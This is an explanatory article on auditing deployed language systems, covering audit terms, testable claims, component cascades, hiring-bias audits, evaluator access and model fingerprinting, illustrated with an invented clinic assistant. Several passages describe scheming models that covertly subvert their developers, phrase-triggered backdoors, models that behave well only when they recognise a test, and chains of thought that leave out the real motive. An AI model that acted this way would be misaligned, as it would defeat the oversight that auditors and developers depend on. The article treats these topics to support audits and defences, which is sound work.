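# Auditing deployed language systems: explainability tools, audit reports and assurance of safe behaviour

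## What an audit of a language system is

An audit of a language system is a systematic check of a deployed chatbot, agent or text classifier against stated criteria, ending in a reported conclusion. The system includes the language model and everything else that shapes behaviour in use: the operator's standing instructions, the documents and tools the model can draw on, the filters around it and the screen on which people read the result.

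Nobody can yet trace a language model's answer with the certainty that a financial auditor can trace a payment through a ledger, because the model's behaviour comes from billions of numbers that no one wrote by hand. Auditors therefore rely heavily on testing. Researchers have also built explainability tools that aim to show why a model gave a particular answer, but how much these tools add to an audit is an open question. It is also unclear how far even a careful audit justifies an outsider's trust in the system.

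### The model and the system around it

A language model computes how probable each possible continuation of a text is. It processes text as tokens, which are words or fragments of words. The model turns each token into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. Each layer recomputes the lists using the weights, a large set of numbers that the developer fixed in training. The list that a layer computes for one token is called an activation. The model uses the last layer's output to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Software then samples a token, which means drawing one according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. Many current models write out reasoning in this way before they answer, and that reasoning is called the chain of thought.

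Sampling matters to an auditor because a system can give different answers to the same question. For example, a hypothetical clinic assistant answers patients' messages in 200,000 conversations a month, of which 2,000 mention emergency symptoms. After the words "With chest pain you should", its model gives "call" a probability of 0.95 and "wait" a probability of 0.03. If every emergency conversation reached that point, about 60 patients a month would be told to wait. A tester who tried the question once would have a 97% chance of missing the problem.

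The clinic rents its model from a developer and has built a system around it. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives GPT-5 as an example of a model and ChatGPT as an example of a system, which joins several models to a chat interface, web access and other software. The invented clinic assistant adds a system prompt that gives the model standing instructions, document retrieval that finds passages in the clinic's leaflets and inserts them into the model's input, and an output filter that blocks certain replies. Any of these can cause a failure while the model works as its developer intended. Retrieval might supply an outdated telephone number from a leaflet, which the model then copies accurately. The filter might block a reply about overdose that included advice to call an ambulance.

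*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models, uses the term "abstraction error" for the mistake of testing one component and drawing conclusions about the whole. *Testing Real World GenAI Systems*, from Singapore's AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit under the government's media and technology regulator, gives two reasons why this mistake is easy to make. A working application must suit its particular context, and a clinic tolerates far less made-up information than an internal helpdesk does. The application also connects the model to existing data and processes, each of which can fail.

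### Audit, evaluation, red-teaming, certification and assurance

People use these five words loosely, often for the same piece of work. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) defines the first, "audit", more strictly. In its *Guidelines for auditing management systems* (2026), an audit is an independent and documented process in which auditors gather objective evidence and judge how far the organisation fulfils the audit criteria. The criteria are requirements, and the evidence is verifiable information relevant to them. A finding is the result of comparing the two, and the auditor draws the conclusion from all the findings together.

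For the invented clinic assistant, one criterion might require every reply about emergency symptoms to tell the patient to call an ambulance. Transcripts of 300 test conversations would be evidence, and four replies without that advice would support a finding of nonconformity. The auditor would still have to conclude whether the clinic may keep claiming that its assistant handles emergencies safely. ISO wrote the guidelines for auditing management systems, the policies and processes an organisation uses to pursue its objectives. ISO allows the guidelines to be used for other audits if the auditors have the special competence needed, which is a demanding requirement for a language system.

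*A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) states that an effective external audit must determine an outcome, such as pass or fail, so that others can act on it. Some audits are required by law. For example, New York City's Local Law 144 requires independent audits of companies that use AI to inform employment decisions (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, *Auditing large language models*, 2023).

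"Evaluation" is a broader term than "audit". *Frontier AI Auditing* uses it for any activity that measures or analyses the properties of AI systems or of the organisations that operate them, and reserves "verification" for confirming whether a specific claim is true. For example, two government bodies, the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested models before release and found safety problems that the developers then addressed. Such an evaluation can be useful even without an agreed standard for the model to meet.

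In red-teaming, testers act as a system's adversaries. The method comes from cybersecurity. According to *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), its main aim is to cover the whole range of harms a system could cause, but it still lacks a coherent theory. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) treats it as one part of testing and evaluation, to be used alongside other methods. Singapore ran an AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge and announced its evaluation report in February 2025, according to *Singapore*, by the law firm Baker McKenzie. In an ordinary evaluation of the clinic assistant, the evaluator would send it a representative sample of emergency messages and measure how often it fails. A red team would look for any wording that causes a failure, such as a patient joking about chest pain. Its successes prove that the failure can happen, but they don't give a failure rate, because the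 team chose messages that were likely to cause failures.

Certification is a formal attestation that a product or organisation meets a standard. An audit may form the basis for certification, but Mökander and colleagues distinguish the two because certification also needs a predefined standard and institutions that protect the integrity of the process. Medical devices already go through testing and certification before launch, and Mökander and colleagues suggest adding audits to those procedures for devices that contain language models.

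All this work should produce assurance, which is justified confidence, for someone who did not do the checking, that a stated claim about the system is true. A safety case is one way to present the grounds for that confidence. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. Singapore's Global AI Assurance Pilot, an attempt to build a market for assurance, matched 17 organisations that had deployed AI applications with 16 specialist testing firms. The AI Verify Foundation required that the application be live or about to go live, that an outside party do the testing, and that the test cover the application as well as the model. It limited the pilot to technical testing and excluded process compliance. Because the pilot's primary aim was to codify norms for testing, it is better evidence of how outsiders can test an application than of whether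 the 17 organisations' applications were safe. The OECD's *Global AI Assurance Sandbox* (2026) lists a successor that has run since July 2025.

Some writers use "assurance" for the activity as well as the result. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (2026) uses it for an examination of both technology and process, and reserves "audit" for an examination of the technology alone. The paper gives tone as part of the reason, since "audit" suggests punishment after a failure and "assurance" suggests continuing improvement.

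### Explainability and interpretability

The clinic can tell from four failed replies that something is wrong, but not whether the fault lies in the prompt, the retrieved leaflets, the filter or the model. If it lies in the model, the cause is hard to trace. *Towards Transparent AI* (Palikhe, Yu and colleagues, 2025) attributes this to the model's many layers and the very long lists of numbers in which it encodes what it has learned.

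Researchers call the effort to trace such causes explainability or interpretability, but they disagree about what each term means. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) uses interpretability to mean how easily a person can understand a model's inner workings, and explainability for methods that give insight from outside without necessarily revealing the mechanism. projectvail's *Building a Vocabulary for AI Assurance* illustrates a similar division with a model that refuses to say how to bypass a Wi-Fi password. An explanation might be that the topic is associated with unauthorised access, which the model is designed to avoid. An interpretability account would describe what happens inside the model to produce the refusal.

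The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST, 2021) also argued that explainability and interpretability are distinct requirements, but its definitions come close to reversing the other usage. According to the summary in FinRegLab's *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, NIST uses explainability to mean describing the process that led to an output, and interpretability to mean putting the output in context for the user.

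Practitioners are no more consistent. *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025) reports on a small sample of 15 interviews. Seven interviewees treated "explainability" and "interpretability" as interchangeable, while ten took interpretability to mean understanding the model itself, whatever the particular output. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) distinguishes the two terms but then uses them loosely for the same thing.

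An explainability tool is any method that gives a reason for a model's output, whether or not it looks inside the model. A simple example is deleting one phrase from a patient's message and checking whether the reply changes. An interpretability tool is an explainability tool that reads or changes the model's internal activity. This distinction matters to an auditor because interpretability tools need access to the model's internals, which a clinic renting its model may not have. Either kind of tool can mislead by producing a plausible explanation with low faithfulness, which is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually drove the output. *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that studying models' internal mechanisms is indispensable, but that existing methods only partially explain them and only cover processes simpler than the models' high-level abilities.

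### Who carries out the audit

ISO classifies audits by the auditor's relation to the organisation being audited. In a first-party audit, the organisation audits itself or has someone do so on its behalf, as when the invented clinic's quality team checks the assistant. A second-party audit is conducted by someone with an interest in the organisation, such as a customer. The clinic would be conducting one if it inspected the developer whose model it rents. Independent bodies, including certifiers and regulators, conduct third-party audits, so a health regulator's inspection would be third-party.

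The labels are used inconsistently when the audited organisation pays the auditor. Suppose the clinic pays a testing firm to audit the assistant. Under ISO's wording this is a first-party audit, because the firm acts on the clinic's behalf. *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024) classes audits by the developer's paid contractors as second-party and reserves "third-party" for organisations with no contractual tie. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) would call the firm an external auditor, and also reserves "third-party" for auditors whom the audited organisation did not hire. *Outsider Oversight* (2022) notes that some people would call the same firm a third party, even though being paid by the clinic may rule it out as external oversight. Readers who see "third-party audit" on a product page therefore learn little unless they also know who chose and paid the auditor.

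### Governance, model and application audits

Mökander and colleagues classify audits by what the auditor examines. A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews the company's management and quality control, assembles a record of how it designed, trained and tested the model, and maps who is responsible for what.

A model audit examines a model after its initial training and before anyone adapts it to a product. Because the model does not yet have a single intended use, the auditor needs to assess characteristics that bear on social or ethical risk, carry over predictably to later products and can be measured with existing methods. Examples include performance, robustness to unexpected input, information security (how hard it is to extract training data) and truthfulness. TruthfulQA, one test of truthfulness, has 817 questions from 38 domains and gives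 a percentage score. A high score does not imply that the model will be truthful in a specialised field such as the clinic's.

An application audit covers the finished product and has two parts. A functionality audit checks that the product's purpose is lawful, ethical and within the uses the model's developer intended. An impact audit examines how the outputs affect users and their surroundings, whatever the product's purpose, both before launch and through continued monitoring afterwards. The application audit must also check for the limitations documented in the model audit. Logs from the application should reach the developer, and the governance audit covers the developer's arrangements for using them.

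Mökander and colleagues argue that auditing applications is not enough, even if harm depends on use, because some risks, such as those in the choice of training data, are best managed at the source. *Frontier AI Auditing* goes further, arguing that the audit of a downstream company is fully credible only if someone has also audited the underlying model or system. This is difficult for the clinic, which can commission an application audit whenever it likes but depends on its supplier for audits of the other two layers.

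The scheme also has no layer that focuses mainly on the clinic's own decision-making, even though clinic staff can rewrite the system prompt in an afternoon. Mökander and colleagues considered governance audits for the companies that build on rented models but left them out as too hard to carry out across so many scattered firms. An application audit should still check that the clinic monitors outputs and has procedures for failures.

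### From the first staged audits to the order of work

Mökander and colleagues trace AI auditing as a field of study to *Auditing Algorithms*, a 2014 article by Sandvig and colleagues. Journalists and academics did much of the early work, testing deployed products from outside. In the best-known case, researchers showed that commercial face-analysis software made more errors on darker-skinned women than on lighter-skinned men, and the companies quickly improved it. Such audits usually took place after the harm had occurred, and the investigators could see only the products' outputs.

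In *Closing the AI Accountability Gap*, Raji, Smart and colleagues (2020) responded with a staged audit that a company's own staff carry out before launch. In the scoping stage, the auditors review the intended use and its likely social impact. During mapping, they record who built what and begin a failure modes and effects analysis, a technique from safety engineering that lists the ways a product could fail. Next, they collect the documents that should exist about the data and the model. They then test the system, starting with the most serious risks, and deliberately try to make it fail. In the final stage, reflection, they compare the results with the principles the company declared at the start, agree a repair plan with the engineers and write the report.

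Two imagined clients show the range of outcomes. A smile detector for photo booths might need retraining on more varied faces, while a tool to screen for child abuse might never go ahead. Raji and colleagues concede the weakness of the design: internal auditors share an interest with the organisation they examine, and the audit can sink into reputation management. Their stages predate today's chat systems, but the sequence has lasted. It largely matches the order in which ISO sets out the conduct of an audit, from first contact to follow-up. For a language system, the steps run as follows:

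1. Establish who wants the audit, for what purpose, and whether it is feasible.
2. Fix the scope (which system, which version, which uses) and the criteria.
3. Negotiate access, which can range from sending messages and reading replies to inspecting the model's internals.
4. Review the documents and plan the tests around the most serious risks.
5. Test the behaviour of the whole system and keep the evidence.
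6. Investigate the causes of failures, with explainability tools where they help.
7. Compare the evidence with the criteria, record findings and reach a conclusion.
8. Write the report and deliver it to the people who will rely on it.
9. Judge how much assurance the report supports, and for which claims.
10. Follow up on repairs, and check again when the system changes.

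## Deciding what to audit and against which criteria

An auditor cannot test the statement "the assistant is safe", because it doesn't specify a harm, a use or a version of the system. Comparisons between models can be just as vague. According to Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026), calling a model "safer than its predecessor" means that it scored better on a set of tests that someone built. The first step in scoping an audit is therefore to replace such general statements with claims that evidence could disprove.

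### From "safe" to a claim that could be false

The essay *What Do We Actually Mean by AI Safety?* gives the example of a charity's AI agent that can query donor records and send emails. Its system prompt tells it to keep donors' details confidential. If 10,000 tests produce no leak, the charity could claim that the testers saw no leak, that the agent passed its evaluation, that it will not leak details in use, or that it cannot leak them. The tests alone establish only the first claim. To say the agent passed, the charity also needs a pass mark. A prediction about real use needs evidence that the tests resemble it. To say the agent cannot leak details, the charity needs a barrier outside the model, such as a block on the agent's access to the records. The system prompt is not such a barrier, because it is only more text for the model to process.

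The invented clinic tells patients that its assistant handles emergencies safely, which is a prediction about real use. The auditor and the clinic could restate this as a claim that the assistant fails to advise urgent care in fewer than 1 in 1,000 conversations where a user reports emergency symptoms. With 2,000 such conversations a month, the claim is false if two or more patients a month, on average, do not get the advice. If the assistant told 60 patients a month to wait, the failures would be 30 times that limit.

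No finite number of tests could confirm a claim of zero failures. A limit of one in 1,000 still allows up to 23 missed emergencies a year. Whether that is acceptable is a medical and ethical judgement, which the clinic might defend by comparing the assistant with the nurses who used to answer the same messages. The auditor can check whether the assistant stays within the limit, but not whether the limit is justified.

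The auditor should also agree definitions of the claim's terms before seeing any results, so that nobody can redefine a failure afterwards. If "emergency symptoms" covers only textbook phrases such as "crushing chest pain", the assistant will look better than it is, because real patients write "arm feels heavy and I'm sweating". "Urgent care" has to mean calling an ambulance or going to an emergency department now, so "see your doctor if it continues" counts as a failure. If the assistant misses the symptoms in its first reply and gives the right advice in its fourth, the failure rate will depend on whether the auditor counts replies or conversations. The clinic's claim is about conversations, and the advice must come in the first reply after the patient mentions the symptoms.

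A precise claim also helps readers of the results. In its guidance on third-party evaluations, OpenAI recommends that reports specify which claim the test was designed to support. The software around a model can change how it uses tools or recovers from mistakes, so a result from one set-up may not support a claim about another.

### Mapping the components

The claim is about "the assistant", so the auditor has to establish what that includes. A component map lists everything that can change what the patient reads, who controls it and which version is in use. For the invented clinic assistant it might look like this:

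| Component | Who controls it | What the auditor records | How it could cause a missed emergency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rented model | The developer | Exact version and sampling settings | It reassures a patient who describes vague symptoms |
| System prompt | The clinic | Full text and date | It restricts replies to what the leaflets cover |
| Leaflet retrieval | The clinic | List of leaflets and search settings | It supplies a heartburn leaflet for a heart attack |
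| Output filter | The clinic, using another company's software | Rules and version | It blocks a reply that mentions overdose |
| Message screen | The clinic | App version | It cuts off the last lines of a long reply |

*AI Safety Evaluations Need To Consider Cascading Effects* (Neumann and Singh, 2026) sorts the effects of components into five types, which an auditor can use to check such a map for gaps: adding information, changing how the model behaves, bringing in a user's history or preferences, removing material, and changing how the result appears. The clinic's table lists nothing that brings in a user's history or preferences, so the auditor should ask whether the assistant remembers earlier conversations. If it does, a patient's long record of harmless heartburn might affect its reply when the patient reports a new pain.

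The level of detail depends on who is looking. Neumann and Singh give the example of a content moderation service that looks like one component from outside but contains a model, several filters and a queue for human review. The clinic's filter may also contain several parts, but an auditor who cannot see inside it can still record its version and test what it blocks.

If the clinic used two versions of the model, three system prompts and two sets of filter rules over a year, it may have run as many as 12 configurations of the assistant. Auditors have to name the configuration they audited, and later changes can make their conclusion out of date.

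### Failures between components

Neumann and Singh argue that focusing an audit on the model that writes the replies misses what they call cascades, in which one component's output changes what the next one does and the effects accumulate. In their example, an employee tells a company's mental health chatbot, "I'm feeling overwhelmed". A database adds the employee's recent messages about deadlines and late nights. An outside service classifies the case as a crisis, and the model receives a crisis plan and writes a matching reply. The employee's moment of stress leads to a formal report to the employer, although the model responded sensibly to the information it received.

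The same thing could happen at the invented clinic. A patient writes, "burning in my chest since I climbed the stairs". Retrieval finds the leaflet that best matches these words, which is about heartburn. The system prompt restricts the model to answering from the leaflets, a sensible rule against made-up medical advice. The model complies and suggests an antacid, and the filter finds nothing to block. Each component works when tested separately. Without the leaflet and the rule, the model would have advised an ambulance, so an audit of the model alone could find no failures. But if this happened in ten of the month's 2,000 emergency conversations, the failure rate would be five in 1,000, which is five times the limit.

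Such failures are hard to trace because no single party sees the whole chain. The clinic can read its prompt and leaflets but not the model's weights, while the developer may know nothing about the leaflets. Renting a model with published weights would only partly help, since the software around it could remain hidden. The chain may also differ from one message to the next, because a classifier can route some messages differently and an AI agent may choose its own tools as it works.

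Testing the complete assistant might catch the antacid failure without any theory of cascades. Neumann and Singh accept that such tests may register the effects of cascades, but argue that they often cannot identify the cause and may miss components that operate only under certain conditions. They support this with reasoning and examples, and do not measure how often cascades cause harm. Because the clinic's claim is about a failure rate, tests of the whole assistant are still the decisive evidence. The map helps the auditor choose conditions to test and find out what the clinic needs to repair.

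### Building an audit around claims

In September 2026, leaders of the companies that build the most capable AI models called for embedded evaluators, outsiders with access to a developer's work similar to an employee's. That month, Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, published *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). It proposes that these evaluators try to verify or falsify the developer's safety claims and report publicly. It concentrates on scheming, in which a model covertly subverts its developers to pursue goals they did not intend.

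"Our model does not scheme" is nearly as vague as "our assistant is safe". A companion piece, Apollo Research's *Towards embedded evaluations for scheming propensities* (2026), narrows the question to whether models ever try to subvert the mechanisms that align and control them or their successors. It then sets out four claims that a developer must be able to make with confidence:

1. Training did not reward subversion.
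2. Strong evaluations and red-teaming suggest that the model has no propensity for it.
3. The model never attempted it while in use inside the company.
4. Monitoring would detect reasoning about subversion.

Each claim needs different evidence: training records for the first, test results for the second and logs of internal use for the third. The third is the easiest to refute, since one clear attempt is enough, but the hardest to confirm. Clean logs are weak evidence if the model could plan an attempt without leaving a trace, so the third claim depends on the fourth. A list of separate test scores would not show that dependence. The approach is now being tried at OpenAI, where, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), a team of six will spend four months examining areas that match the four claims.

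A weakness of claim-based auditing is that an auditor cannot falsify a claim that nobody makes. The invented clinic could invite scrutiny of its emergency advice but make no claims about patients' privacy. Apollo Research reduces this problem by specifying the claims itself. A legislature can do the same by writing criteria into law.

### Legal criteria for platforms and developers

Article 37 of the EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. "Very large" means at least 45 million average monthly users in the EU. The auditor checks compliance with the Act's duties, which include assessing and reducing risks to society, and gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments or negative. Unless the opinion is positive without comments, the company has a month to set out what it will do about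 the auditor's recommendations. A language system comes under Article 37 only if it is part of such a service or the European Commission designates it as one. Many of the duties are broad, so the auditor must decide what counts as, for example, a diligent risk assessment.

The EU's voluntary Code of Practice for general-purpose AI covers the models themselves and gives developers a way to show that they meet duties under the AI Act that have applied since August 2025. The Act set August 2026 as the date from which the Commission could fine developers for breaches. For models that could cause large-scale harm, the Code calls for state-of-the-art evaluations of several risks, including loss of human control. Apollo Research's *The Need for Deeper, White-Box Access* (2026) highlights three of its requirements. The evaluations must be scientifically rigorous, the methods must minimise the chance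 that a model deceives its testers, and decisions about acceptable risk must include a safety margin. These criteria mostly concern the quality of the testing and do not set a maximum failure rate like the clinic's.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. Before releasing a new model, they must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk and disclose how far outside evaluators took part. The law does not require an independent audit. New York's RAISE Act, signed in December 2025, similarly requires large developers to publish safety protocols and report serious incidents to the state. The governor's office gave its start date as 1 January 2027. Under both laws, the company writes much of the standard it will be judged against, so a weak framework is easier to comply with than a strong one.

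None of these laws requires the hypothetical clinic to audit its assistant. They may still help its auditor, because they could require the model's developer to publish documents about the model. The clinic has to draw its own criteria from health and privacy law and from the harms the assistant could cause.

### New York City's hiring law

Local Law 144 is much more specific. *Artificially Inevitable* (2026), from the New York City Public Advocate, describes it as the first law of its kind in the United States. It applies to automated tools that substantially assist or replace human judgement in hiring and promotion. DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* explains that employers must commission an independent bias audit every year, publish the results and tell candidates that they use such a tool. Those who break these rules face civil penalties.

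The central measure is the impact ratio, which is one group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group selected most often. If a tool selects 30% of women and 40% of men, the ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. US federal guidelines from 1978 include a rule of thumb that a ratio below 0.8 may indicate discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no pass or fail threshold, so an employer can publish a ratio of 0.75 and go on using the tool.

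*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* finds that the city's rules do not specify how auditors should get access to the algorithm, what evidence they should collect or how they should interpret it, so auditors make these choices themselves. They may even leave out certain periods of historical data if the published report discloses this. Two competent auditors could therefore report different ratios for the same tool.

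In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright and colleagues describe how 155 student investigators checked 391 employers and found audit reports from 18 of them, fewer than 5%, and notices to candidates from 13. The other employers did not necessarily break the law. Some may not have used automated tools, and others may have decided that their tools did not "substantially assist" a decision. Outsiders cannot distinguish these cases from violations, which is the problem the title refers to.

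The New York State Comptroller later reviewed how the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025, and found that the department had not resolved the uncertainty. In a sample of 32 companies, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible breaches where the department had found one, according to *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026). The department had particular trouble when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised the department's handling of complaints and the accuracy of its compliance reviews.

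Enforcement may now become stricter. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026), a law firm's alert from November, tells businesses to expect more aggressive action from the department, which has a new commissioner and more money and staff. That warning is about the department's work in general. Better enforcement of Local Law 144 would mainly produce more audits, without widening what they measure.

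### Clean reports on harmful systems

Galdon Clavell and González Sendino reviewed audits under Local Law 144 while building software to automate them. *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems* (2025) identifies problems with the choice of metrics, the reliability of the data and the groups the law includes. Their company, Eticas.ai, has a commercial interest in auditing, but readers can see why these problems matter with simple arithmetic.

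The required ratios cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not disability. If a video interview tool selected 30% of men and 30% of women, with equal rates across racial groups, but rejected every applicant with a speech impairment, all the published ratios would still be 1.0.

Pooling data can also hide harm. The city's rules let an auditor pool records from several employers that use the same tool. Suppose two employers each have 1,000 male and 1,000 female applicants. At the first, the tool selects 40% of the men and 50% of the women. At the second, it selects 40% of the men and 20% of the women, a ratio of 0.5. The pooled selection rates are 40% for men and 35% for women. Their ratio is 0.875, which is above the federal rule of thumb and hides the disparity at the second employer.

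The invented clinic's claim has similar gaps. An assistant that ended every reply with "go to the emergency department now" would meet the criterion because it would never miss an emergency, but it would also give that advice in the month's 198,000 non-emergency conversations. The clinic therefore needs a second claim that limits false alarms. Even a limit of one in 100 would allow 1,980 needless referrals a month, almost as many as there are real emergencies.

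An average can also hide poor performance for one group of patients. If 100 of the 2,000 emergency conversations are in Spanish and the assistant fails in one of those but in none of the English ones, its overall failure rate is one in 2,000. That is within the limit, but the failure rate for Spanish speakers is one in 100, ten times the limit. To rule this out, the clinic would have to apply the limit to each language separately, and the auditor would need enough test conversations in each language to check it.

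## Negotiating access and independence

The invented clinic controls most of its assistant, but the developer decides who may look inside the rented model. The auditor has to negotiate access before testing starts, and the outcome limits which claims the audit can settle. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper and colleagues, 2024) sets out the original argument for generous access. An auditor with black-box access can only send inputs and see outputs, which the paper argues is too little to find some serious faults or to explain the faults that turn up. It argues for white-box access, which lets auditors read or change the model's internals, and for access to documents about how the company built and tested the model.

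*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) separates three things a company can grant: access to the model, information about it, and time. A company may grant a lot of one and little of another. The EU's Code of Practice treats at least 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations, but outside evaluators had about a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In a week, testers can run existing tests and find obvious weaknesses, but they seldom have time to design new tests or repeat the ones that went wrong.

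### What each kind of access can test

Black-box queries suit claims about what users receive. For example, an auditor can use the patients' app to test the clinic's claim that its assistant misses fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergencies. Queries are much weaker evidence that something never happens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10<sup>100</sup> possible messages of 20 tokens, so any set of tests covers a negligible share of them. A model could contain a backdoor, a behaviour that someone trained it to show only after a particular phrase, and pass every test that lacked the phrase.

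Developers can make black-box access more informative without revealing the model's internals. They can offer a version of the model that hasn't been trained to refuse harmful requests, or let the auditor switch off the filters. If a clinic's assistant won't discuss an overdose, switching off its filters would show whether the filters or the model is responsible.

Output probabilities make estimates more precise. In the hypothetical reply about chest pain, the model gives "wait" a probability of 0.03. An auditor who could only sample replies would expect about nine "wait" answers in 300 attempts, but could easily get anywhere from 3 to 15, which would give an estimate between 0.01 and 0.05. An auditor who can see output probabilities reads 0.03 from a single query. But that figure covers only the next token in one text. A dangerous reply can be worded in many ways, and the probabilities don't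 explain why the model is likely to produce any of them.

A raw chain of thought is one that the developer has not edited or summarised. Charnock and colleagues note that it can help evaluators tell whether a model refused a task or was unable to do it, and notice dangerous patterns of reasoning. If the clinic assistant wrote "the leaflet is about heartburn, so recommend an antacid", the auditor would know to examine the retrieval step. Reasoning that shows nothing suspicious cannot establish that a model has no hidden motive, because the model may leave out what actually drove its answer.

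Fine-tuning means training a finished model further on a small set of examples. An auditor can use it to test whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or only refuses to show it. If a few hundred examples are enough to make the model give detailed instructions for an attack, the knowledge was probably already in the model. Fine-tuning therefore gives a better estimate of the most a model could do, but it does not measure how often the unaltered model would give such instructions to an ordinary user. A failed attempt may only mean that the auditor chose poor examples.

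Access to activations lets an auditor examine what the model computes as it produces an answer. The auditor can also steer the model by changing those activations while it runs, then check whether its behaviour changes. Full white-box access also includes gradients, which measure how much a small change in each input or weight would alter the output. Gradients can guide a search for wordings that cause failures, whereas a black-box tester has to guess. With these methods, an auditor can begin to test claims about hidden behaviour, such as whether a model behaves well only when it recognises a test. Later sections explain how the methods work and how often they mislead. Reading activations, however accurately, cannot test claims about the company's conduct.

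To test those claims, an auditor needs documents, such as training records, and access to staff. For a 2025 review of an Anthropic risk report, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most capable AI models, received unpublished evidence from existing internal material, written answers to its questions, and interviews with key employees. SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed the chemical and biological sections of another Anthropic report. It received 110 extra pages and answers to more than 70 further questions over two months, according to the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026).

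Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains why testing a finished model cannot replace evidence from inside the company. Some of the gravest risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release, and many depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model. An auditor can check whether the company's documents support a claim, but the company chooses which documents to provide, and the auditor may not know which are missing. Interviews help because an employee can mention an incident that no document describes.

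Charnock and colleagues group the options for evaluator access into three levels, which they match to the EU Code's standard of "appropriate" access, a term the Code does not define. The levels describe how much an evaluator may see, unlike the AI Assurance Levels in *Frontier AI Auditing*, which describe how much confidence an audit can justify.

| Access level | Access to the model | Information | When it might suit |
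|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Black-box, sometimes with raw chain of thought | Minimal, such as the system prompt and a list of safeguards | A minor update or a low-risk model |
| AL2 | Some internals, output probabilities and fine-tuning | Substantial, such as testing methods and the measured performance of filters | A large gain in capability |
| AL3 | Full activations, gradients and custom training | Comprehensive, such as full internal test reports | A step change in capability, or a release that depends on the result |

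A higher level of access is not always better. An auditor with black-box access to the whole assistant and a copy of the system prompt could find the clinic's antacid failure, which an auditor with white-box access to the model alone would miss.

### Theft, trade secrets and cost

Developers have good reasons to limit access. Someone who steals a model's weights can run it without the developer's safeguards. Even without the weights, researchers have worked out details of a model's size and architecture from its output probabilities. An evaluator who works for several companies may unintentionally carry one company's methods to another. A record of successful attacks on a model's filters would also be useful to a criminal.

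Attackers also target evaluators. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole one of its access keys in March and used up a substantial amount of credit. In May, attackers probed its public-facing systems and tried but failed to reach internal data through an entry point METR had exposed by mistake. METR believes the attackers obtained no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near-misses and spent more on security. The stolen key worked only for public models. The theft would have been much more serious if the key had given access to an unreleased model without safeguards.

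The usual way to protect a model during an audit is to have the evaluator work on the developer's systems. Charnock and colleagues describe interfaces through which an evaluator can request activations or run fine-tuning while the weights stay on the developer's servers. To protect documents, a company can provide a secure reading room, set accounts to expire automatically, and log every file a visitor opens. Banks, drug companies and nuclear operators already admit inspectors under comparable rules. These measures make copying harder, but evaluators can still remember what they see. Anthropic therefore withholds most information about its models' architecture even from evaluators with extensive access, reasoning that a leak would be damaging and the information is seldom relevant to risk.

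Confidential computing offers stronger technical protection by running the audit in a secure enclave, a sealed part of a processor that keeps data encrypted in memory so that even the machine's owner cannot read it. The developer could load its weights and the auditor its secret test questions. The enclave would release only the agreed results, so the auditor would not get the weights and the developer could not train its next model on the questions. However, Charnock and colleagues point out that enclaves require all parties to be online at the same time, and that privacy-preserving methods in general probably need to become more efficient before companies can use them reliably at scale.

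The objection about cost is harder to answer with technology. Someone has to set up accounts, answer questions and supervise visitors, and a longer evaluation can delay a release. A single liaison officer and standard contract terms would reduce the work. Charnock and colleagues think the benefits might outweigh the burdens, partly because companies already volunteer for outside assessments. But those assessments have mostly been shallow and short, so companies' willingness to undergo them is weak evidence that deeper access would be worth the burden.

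### Checking that the tested model is the one in use

A developer may change a model between testing and release, and a 20-day evaluation leaves more time for changes. After release, the same product name can refer to a different version. The auditor therefore needs evidence that the model answering patients is the one that was tested.

An auditor can fingerprint a model by sending it a fixed set of prompts during the audit and recording the output probabilities. Later, the auditor sends the same prompts to the live service to check whether it runs the same model. If the model and settings are unchanged, the probabilities should match except for small rounding differences between machines.

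An auditor who sees only text needs many more queries. Suppose an altered model says "wait" 6% of the time instead of 3%. In 100 replies from each version, the auditor would expect six and three, a gap that chance often produces. In 1,000 replies from each, the auditor would expect 60 and 30, and chance would produce a gap that large only about once in a thousand comparisons. The auditor should send these prompts through ordinary patient accounts, because a developer that recognised an auditor's account could direct it to a better model. Matching results still wouldn't prove that the two versions are identical, since they might differ only on prompts that the auditor didn't try.

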